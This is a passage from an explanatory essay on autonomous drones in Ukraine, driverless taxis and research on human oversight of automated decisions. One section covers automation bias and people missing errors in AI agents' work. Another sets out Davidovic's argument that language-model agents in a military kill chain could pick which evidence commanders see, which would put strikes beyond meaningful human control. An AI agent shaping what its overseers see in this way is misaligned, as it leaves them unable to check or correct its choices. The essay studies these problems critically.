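The missing antennas and the radio silence show that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but not that it was choosing a target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone can also follow a preprogrammed route. A cruise missile sent to fixed coordinates needs no radio link either. The crucial evidence is therefore the recognition code, and the description of that code comes from the Ukrainian side. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, but this confirms only the hardware, which is on sale to students and hobbyists.

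It is also unclear how much of the evidence came from the drone that killed the three people. The reporters photographed the computers inside two drones that had failed to explode, but the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in their article. Meduza cites Ukrainian officials as saying that the computer in the drone that struck the city was readable, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* refers to modules from this attack and from intact test drones. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), however, attributes the data to drones that hit the ground without exploding. If that is right, the investigators inferred what the fatal drone was doing from others of the same type.

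Accounts of what the drone hit also differ. On the night of the strike, RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) reported a statement from the regional administration that a drone had struck the grounds of the filling station and damaged cars there. It gave a toll of two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. In the later accounts, the drone never reached the station. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded. Tom's Hardware specifies that it hit the wall of an apartment building, with people sheltering below. The accounts may still be compatible, since an explosion beside the station could have damaged cars on the forecourt, and another drone from the group may have landed there.

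Russia has probably flown Molniya drones that can pick their own targets. It is plausible, but less certain, that one of them was choosing its own target when it killed these three people. That claim relies on investigators from one side of a war, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher, called the deaths the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of targeting killing civilians, but in Rzeczpospolita's account she said this depended on the findings holding up.

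Even if every finding is correct, the software only had to choose which object to hit at a filling station that people had already decided to attack. That is enough to make the drone an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, but it is a much narrower choice than finding a target somewhere in a city. The three people apparently died because the drone flew into a building, not because it mistook them for something else. The strike is therefore better evidence that Russia is willing to use such weapons near civilians than of how well they recognise targets.

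People in Zaporizhzhia have started to adapt to both kinds of drone. They have hung roughly 240 miles of netting over roads and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks so that the software will not recognise the tanks.

### How common are drones that choose their own targets?

In April 2026, three months before the strike, The Decoder reported that full autonomy did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield, but it was restating the CSIS report of March 2025, which was mostly about Ukraine's own forces. Bondar's report on Russia, also from April 2026, concluded instead that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

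That system was the V2U, another small attack drone. Ukrainian specialists who took apart captured examples found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets but none of the communication equipment an operator would need. The drones also seemed to select targets independently and to fly in groups by recognising markings painted on one another. Tom's Hardware dates their use in combat to February 2025, a month before CSIS published its assessment that autonomy was not yet present in the war. Bondar's report also mentions civilian casualties from the V2U, though "casualties" can mean the wounded.

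Part of the disagreement is over what "autonomy" means. In its 2025 report, CSIS used the word for a system that can accomplish its goals with little supervision in complex and unpredictable environments. A drone that flies to an address and looks for a propane tank falls well short of that. It still meets the lower bar for an autonomous weapon, which can choose its own targets even if it does so badly. Bondar has also said, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*, that the technology for drones that need little or no human intervention has yet to fulfill its promise.

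Ukraine has also tested drones that select targets independently. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said that it tested them in 2026 against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that no civilians died. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. But Krone reported after the Zaporizhzhia strike that Ukraine was not yet using such drones and that a person still had to order each attack. No Ukrainian law requires a person to give that order. The simplest explanation for the conflicting reports is that both armies have tried out drones that choose targets, while the drones they use in large numbers still attack what an operator has picked.

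This may not last. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis, told NPR that a side that kept people in its decisions would lose to one that did not, because machines decide in microseconds and human control can take minutes or even days. Speed is a real advantage for an interceptor facing a swarm of incoming drones, but the advantage is less obvious when the target is a fuel tank that stays in place. Jamming is probably the stronger pressure toward automation, since it can cut off the operator even when the side using the drone wants to keep human control.

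### Driverless taxis

Fully automated decisions are already routine on the roads. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs Level 4 taxis with nobody at the wheel. They had driven 127 million miles this way by September 2025, and in early 2026 the company reported about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

Waymo's largest rival is Apollo Go, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. Apollo Go reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, and by then its cars had covered about 140 million kilometres without a driver. Pony.ai and WeRide also operate driverless taxis in Chinese cities.

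Some "robotaxis" don't belong in this group. When Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the passenger seat and could stop the car. That employee was on the loop, like a sailor watching a Phalanx, so a good safety record from such a service would be partly due to the employee.

### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

The most detailed evidence concerns Waymo. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) counts every crash, whoever caused it, in the 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by the end of January 2025. It compares the rate per mile with that of human drivers in the same cities, using police records and adjusting for unreported injury crashes.

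The cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and those that injured cyclists 82% less. The largest difference was at junctions, where injury crashes between vehicles were 96% less frequent. In Waymo's later count over 127 million miles, the cars had about 90% fewer serious crashes.

Insurance claims show the same pattern. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found two bodily injury claims, compared with the roughly 26 that human drivers would have produced. Claims are a useful second measure because they depend on who was liable as well as who was hit.

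These results are strong but limited. Waymo staff did the crash comparison, and Swiss Re worked with Waymo on its study. The human benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars without automatic brakes, so a sober driver in a new car would be a tougher standard. Waymo also chose where to operate, and most of the miles were on city streets in places with little snow. The comparison left out motorways.

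Deaths are even harder to compare because they are so rare. Driving in the United States causes a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average drivers covering 56.7 million miles would be expected to have fewer than one fatal accident. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls below 5% only when n reaches about 3/r. Using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock calculated in the RAND Corporation's *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

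A perfect record is also impossible in practice, because other drivers can cause fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo taxi, and killed a person in another car. A count of deaths "involving" self-driving cars would include this one, even though the taxi's software made no relevant mistake.

The software does make mistakes, including some that few people would make repeatedly. In May 2025, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because they could run into chains and gates across the road. In December 2025, it recalled 3,067 after cars in Austin and Atlanta drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Austin's school district had counted about 20 cases. A recall here means a software update, which can reach the whole fleet quickly, but the fault it fixes was also in the whole fleet.

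The worst known failure involved Cruise, then Waymo's main American competitor. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but still struck her. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as designed after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but nobody had adequately prepared the car for a person underneath it. Cruise recalled 950 cars, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business the following year.

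### What remote staff decide

Waymo says that software controls the steering and brakes of its driverless taxis, even when a remote worker is helping. Driverless taxi companies employ people who can see through the cars' cameras, which has led to suspicions that these workers drive the cars from an office. According to Waymo, its workers answer questions from the software. If cones block part of a street, for example, the software may send a question about which lane is closed, and a worker can reply or propose a path. The software takes the response into account as it drives.

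Of the four steps, the remote worker helps to analyse the scene and sometimes to select an action, and the car carries out the action. A car that waits for an answer before moving has a human in the loop for that decision, which works because a stationary taxi can usually wait. The worker cannot help in this way in an emergency, such as when a child runs into the road, because the car has no time to ask.

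In 2023, Cruise's chief executive said that its cars were getting remote assistance from people 2 to 4% of the time in complex city traffic. A company can therefore truthfully call a taxi driverless while relying on remote staff, and the taxi's crash figures reflect the combined performance of the software and those staff.

Relying on remote staff can also cause failures. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them. But the software sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm this decision. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and some taxis stood still in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo responded by changing the software so that the cars could make more of these decisions without confirmation.

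## Does a human check make an automated decision better?

A human check improves an automated decision only if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. Experiments now give a fair idea of how often people do each in tasks such as reading scans and identifying aircraft. There is much less evidence for real weapons and cars, and most of it comes from accidents.

### People and AI together

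*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together performed. To compare tasks scored in different ways, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

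Combinations of people and AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (g = −0.23). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a human in the loop does. If only task performance had mattered, using the stronger of the two alone would have been better on average.

People and the AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One team found both effects in experiments that used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

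| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With hotel reviews, people changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, a net loss of 4 correct answers in every 100. With birds, there was a net gain of 17 in every 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. If so, a human check does least for accuracy where the machine already outperforms people, which is where the case for automation is strongest.

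The pattern is the same with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and read studies of generative AI, which produces text and images. The October 2026 results cover 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier analysis. People and AI together again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers themselves checked just 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong. They also included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the models tested must be weaker than today's.

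However, a human check may be well worth having even if it lowers average performance, for example if a reviewer spoils four routine answers but stops one disastrous one. The pooled results don't show how often that happens. Experiments in which researchers deliberately make the AI wrong are more informative.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Most experiments test only the first kind of error.

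A review of AI in medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. All of them could see the scans, so they did not lack evidence.

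Training in AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and consulting ChatGPT-4o's suggestions was optional. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but a better one would not necessarily have protected the doctors, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

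### Experiments on military decisions

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds for each image. After answering, they usually received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

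People who knew a little about AI deferred to it most. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. These main results show who is easily swayed, but they don't show who makes the most errors, because switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong.

A later version of the experiment did measure errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets training to be officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from the original survey. In the easier rounds, where the image showed enough to work out the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. Cadets also switched their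 answers nearly twice as often when the AI was described as extensively tested.

This is encouraging evidence that military training helps, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice images right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill may not explain the whole gap. They could not adjust for the three years between the two surveys, during which people heard much more about AI.

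Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than automation bias. That figure is probably much too high, because the number of trials is about what one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which people had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

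People are far more easily swayed when they can't check the evidence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to remember the symbol, listen to a robot's opinion, which was chosen at random, and decide whether to fire a missile.

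When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the laboratory changed their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In a second experiment, 423 online participants changed theirs 67% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. A machine that only displayed its answer as text was almost as persuasive as a talking humanoid.

These numbers are alarming, since the participants had seen a reminder that mistakes could kill children. But they could not look at the symbol again and were not told whether their earlier answers were right, so they had little chance of discovering that the robot was guessing. It was not foolish to defer to a robot that might have recalled the symbol better than they did. Holbrook and colleagues did not recruit soldiers or model the task on military procedure. Their results are most relevant to strikes in which the person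 approving has no evidence of what the target is beyond the machine's identification.

It is less clear that people defer to machines more than to other people. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an adviser, a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war, and received written advice from their adviser to minimise the total. After the advice, 49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the person changed their choice. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians instead. The study had no control group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, a commander who is easily swayed by software may be swayed just as easily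 by a staff officer.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Errors are harder to notice when they are rare. If software is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who checks 200 cases a day will come across about one error per working week. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore make the supervision worse, though the total number of errors may still fall.

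In 2018, Uber was testing self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, with an employee at the wheel to take over if the software failed. On the night of 18 March, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the street. According to federal crash investigators, the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. The employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone until about a second before the crash. The investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the harm.

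They gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation. The company had cut the crew from two people to one and rarely checked recordings of its drivers. It had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had not designed that software to brake hard in an emergency. Uber relied on the driver to do that, so having a person on the loop was a reason to leave out an automatic safeguard that didn't depend on anyone's attention.

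Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. The conviction is often cited as an example of blame falling on the nearest operator.

People who rely on a machine for a long time may also lose the skill they need to check it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a Polish study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, in which doctors' unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Less experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of patients before using AI, 39.5% while using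 it and 36.3% afterwards. The first and last figures did not differ significantly after adjustment for differences between patients. Experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

The Norwegian results make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden some loss of skill. We can't learn much from either study about safety drivers or missile crews, who may go months without doing the task by hand.

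### Mistakes in war

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in separate incidents, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures. The software for tracking aircraft and telling friend from foe went wrong, and the army usually left the system on its automatic settings.

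Britain's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado shows that the crew could refuse to fire, but that almost everything they knew about the aircraft came from the system that had misidentified it. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, so the crew believed they were the target, and they had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising threats, not false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a wider picture of who was flying nearby.

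Overruling a machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger aircraft with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

Much less is certain about Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that staff often spent about 20 seconds checking each person the system marked before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

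Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They rely on a later Washington Post investigation to argue that how Lavender was used reflected how much certainty commanders required before a strike. Outsiders cannot settle this without the army's records. But if the later account is right, commanders made the main human decision when they set that threshold, which applied to many people at once.

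The American equivalent is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help find and select targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, one US Army corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the war against Iran that began in February 2026, it reportedly gave commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days.

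According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average. But many officers can work at the same time, and they may have prepared some targets in advance, so we can't tell from this pace how long anyone spent on each target.

One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary investigation had found the United States at fault. Other press reports, citing American officials, blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and the public doesn't know what Maven displayed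 about the building or what the people who approved the strike checked.

It is too early, then, to call Minab a case of automation bias. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful officer who checked Maven's output against the same old records would have found a match. Staff in the Robodebt pilots had a similar problem when they reviewed debts using the tax data that had produced them.

### What helps people catch errors

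To catch a machine's error, reviewers need evidence unaffected by that error. Before Robodebt, welfare officers could telephone an employer, and a missile crew can check with another radar station. Adding a second reviewer provides little extra protection if both look at the same faulty record.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that people make their own judgement before they see the machine's, give reasons whether they agree or disagree, and have a workload that leaves time to think. It also recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which they agreed. These measures are sensible, but the first is not enough by itself. Participants in Holbrook's experiments committed to an answer before the robot spoke and could take as long as they liked. Most still deferred to the robot, because neither a first judgement nor extra time could bring back the missing symbol.

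People may not know which evidence they need, even when evidence is available. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people supervising AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, as the agents wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about as confident on tasks where they missed the defects as on tasks where they found them.

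Better displays have had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in *AutoAnalysis* people gained more from AI that gave explanations.

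Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising than having a person repeat it. In the 2026 results, people and AI performed better together when they handled different parts of a task. This compares different experiments, so some other difference between them could explain the result. The result is consistent with Waymo's practice of asking a remote worker which lane is closed while leaving the steering to the car.

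A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing orders tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the resulting errors come from the organisation, not from any soldier's automation bias. Training in critical thinking would not help a soldier who has to follow such an order, or a clerk whose manager counts every refusal as a delay.

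Organisations can test whether their reviewers are paying attention by planting errors, as airport security does when it inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If the manager altered 2% of the 200 daily cases, the reviewer who met one real error a week would also meet four planted ones a day. The manager would need to remove the alterations before anything took effect. Errors would no longer be rare, and the manager could estimate the share that the reviewer catches, which is the hardest number in the review model to obtain. The estimate would be too high if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones.

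Researchers know little about how well these measures work outside experiments. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on overseeing AI is either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual arguments, with little on how people oversee AI at work.

### When AI chooses the evidence

Most of these measures assume that a person can compare the machine's answer with the facts. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) argues that this assumption fails when AI agents also gather and interpret the facts. The "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

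Davidovic discusses agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Suppose a commander says that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks such an agent to find out which. The agent can choose which cameras to check, send a drone for another look, decide which of two conflicting readings to trust, and draw on earlier missions. It may also decide when to ask a person for help. The commander then sees a summary and approves or rejects a strike.

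Davidovic argues that a commander's approval of a strike is not enough, because human judgement must help explain why the target was hit. Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out the man's alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's choice of what to pass on explains the mistake.

Commanders have always depended on analysts to select information for them, so dependence alone can't be the objection to using an automated agent. But an analyst's selection is a human judgement. When an agent makes the selection, any human judgement has to come from somewhere else.

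One reply is that people exercise control before deployment, when they design and test the agent and set its goals. Davidovic accepts that a person need not decide every step, but thinks these agents put too much distance between the original intention and the result. They break a goal into smaller goals of their own and revise these as circumstances and their stored experience change. So neither the developer's nor the commander's intentions may explain why the agent presented one truck as the target and not another.

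The reply is stronger for simpler systems. Wood and colleagues want people to assess each military system separately instead of debating "AI" in general. They describe a Palantir product that can alert users when conditions they have set are met. An officer who sets an alert for any vehicle crossing a certain bridge has decided beforehand what matters, which is much less true of an officer who tells an agent to look for anything suspicious.

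Davidovic's argument shows that a person's signature at the end may add very little judgement, which matters most to those who want a person to answer for each strike. It doesn't establish that strikes would become less accurate, because testing beforehand could show that an agent finds the right truck more often than human analysts do, even if nobody can explain a particular choice.

It is also unclear how far armies have adopted such agents. Davidovic knows of no public evidence that Lattice, a battlefield management system from the American company Anduril, relies on them. But the US military's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing them for tasks from planning campaigns to carrying out the kill chain. Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and recommends better testing, along with fixed limits that the language model does not interpret. Davidovic doubts that having people monitor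 the agents as they work would be practical, because the agents process too much too quickly. The monitoring would need another AI system, which would have to decide what to show the person.

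## Who bears the costs that the decision-maker does not?

Taking people out of a decision usually saves money or time for whoever makes the change, but other people bear some of the costs and enjoy some of the benefits. Suppose a taxi company saves $200 a day by replacing a driver with software, and the driverless taxi costs other people $250 a day by holding up traffic. The company will automate, although everyone together loses $50 a day. These effects on other people, called externalities, can also hold automation back. If the software costs the company $200 a day more than a driver but prevents $250 a day worth of injuries to pedestrians, the company will keep the driver, and everyone together misses out on $50 a day.

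### Pedestrians, ambulances and blocked streets

A passenger chooses to ride in a driverless taxi, but a pedestrian crossing in front of it hasn't agreed to the risk and gets no ride in return. So far, pedestrians seem to have benefited, since Waymo's cars injured them far less often than human drivers did. Passengers don't pay for this benefit to pedestrians, so a company that looks only at fares will undervalue it. Pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, which weakens the objection that they haven't consented to driverless cars.

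Blocked roads are a clearer example of harm to other people. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that at least three of the Waymo taxis that stalled during the city's power cut on 20 December 2025 directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car by hand.

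SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo had only about 1,000 in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The number probably refers to stops, since ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* cites company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The taxis also didn't cause all the traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the number of dead traffic lights, which is plausible because a third of the city had lost power.

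Waymo lost fares until it resumed service the next afternoon, but anyone waiting for that ambulance bore a cost that the company did not. The city also had to lend staff to help the vehicles. Its head of emergency management told a hearing in March that first responders were turning into "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles" (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

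Seven months later, crowds caused another jam when more than 30 Waymo taxis got stuck in the only parking area for the Fourth of July fireworks and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Driverless cars may also add to ordinary traffic if empty taxis cruise between fares and commuters accept longer trips. Each extra car slows everyone else down a little, and its owner notices only a tiny part of the delay.

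### Would you buy a car that might sacrifice you?

Buyers' choices can also harm other people. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys, which asked a total of 1,928 Americans about cars that would kill their own passengers if this saved more people on the road. Of the 182 people in the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, average approval was 23%.

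People were much less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each type of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them. In the fourth survey, participants rated the self-sacrificing car as highly for its morality as they did as a car for other people, but gave it fewer points as a car they would buy themselves.

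A simple model shows why this is a trap. Suppose everyone spends equal time riding and walking, and that now and then a car has to kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians. Let r be each person's yearly chance of being the passenger when this happens. Each case involves ten pedestrians and one passenger, so the chance of being one of the pedestrians is 10r. The table shows each person's yearly risk of death in units of r.

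| Your car | If all other cars sacrifice passengers | If all other cars protect passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifices you | 1 | 11 |
| Protects you | 0 | 10 |

You are safer in the car that protects you, whatever other people buy. But if everyone buys that car, everyone's risk is 10 instead of 1.

Governments often solve such problems by making everyone follow the same rule. Bonnefon and colleagues found little support for doing so with self-driving cars. In their sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a law requiring it to minimise deaths and 21 with one. They point out that such a law could increase deaths overall by putting people off a safer technology. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 500 deaths a year in a country, and the law would prevent another five a year but delay the cars by one year. The law would take a century to make up for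 the delay.

These surveys are good evidence that what people approve of conflicts with what they want for themselves, but weak evidence of what they would buy. Participants earned 25 cents each, almost none could have owned a self-driving car, and the scenarios told them exactly who would die. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves warned that opinion might change. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) also cautions against drawing early conclusions from public surveys.

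In a related driving-simulator experiment, *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) found that drivers generally spared the larger number of virtual people. The study included a self-sacrifice condition. Its findings support the survey results about moral judgments but don't replicate those about purchasing, because choosing how to steer in a simulator is different from choosing what to buy.

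Driverless taxis change the problem somewhat because the company, not the rider, chooses the software. Few riders are likely to ask what it would do in a case this rare, but the company's paying customers are still the people inside the car.

### When every car has the same fault

Software can also shift risk onto other people by making many cars fail at once. If 10,000 human drivers each have an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of making a serious error today, the expected number of errors is 1. If 10,000 driverless cars share a fault that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being triggered today, the expected number of failures is also 1, but either no car fails or all 10,000 do.

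| | 10,000 independent drivers | 10,000 cars sharing one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures today | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of none | 36.8% | 99.99% |
| Chance of exactly one | 36.8% | 0% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.37% | 0.01% |
| Chance that all fail | Practically zero | 0.01% |

The shared fault would appear about once every 27 years on average. A company that ran the cars for three years would therefore have a 90% chance of keeping a spotless record and learning nothing about the fault. Independent errors, by contrast, give engineers regular small warnings.

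The average failure rate also doesn't show how much damage the failures do, because 10,000 failures on one day can be much worse than one failure a day for 10,000 days. If a city's tow trucks can clear 50 cars an hour, they can quickly remove one stalled taxi, but they would need more than eight days to remove 10,000, and the stalled taxis would block the trucks in the meantime.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped in the road. Gioino reports that some stalled on overpasses and trapped passengers for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

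In San Francisco, the robotaxis' shared weakness was the human check. Cars stalled because too many needed confirmation from the same remote staff at once. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that staff may struggle to clear such a jam if they handle each car separately.

A company can reduce these risks by installing updates on a few cars first and by keeping enough remote staff to handle an emergency. But it pays for the extra staff every day, while many of the benefits go to people outside the company, and only if an emergency happens.

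### Civilians, armed groups and rivals

Most of the harm that weapons do to outsiders falls on people who have even less influence over the army using them than a pedestrian has over a taxi company. An army has a strong reason to stop its weapons from hitting its own soldiers, but a weaker one to protect civilians on the other side, who don't vote for its government or pay for its equipment. In Zaporizhzhia, residents had to put up their own nets against drones.

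Automation could help civilians if software recognised them and called off the attack. But armies will tend to spend too little on this because the harm falls on civilians rather than on them. For example, the mass-produced Molniya drone has crude guidance, which is good enough for an attacker who isn't very concerned about hitting a civilian tractor.

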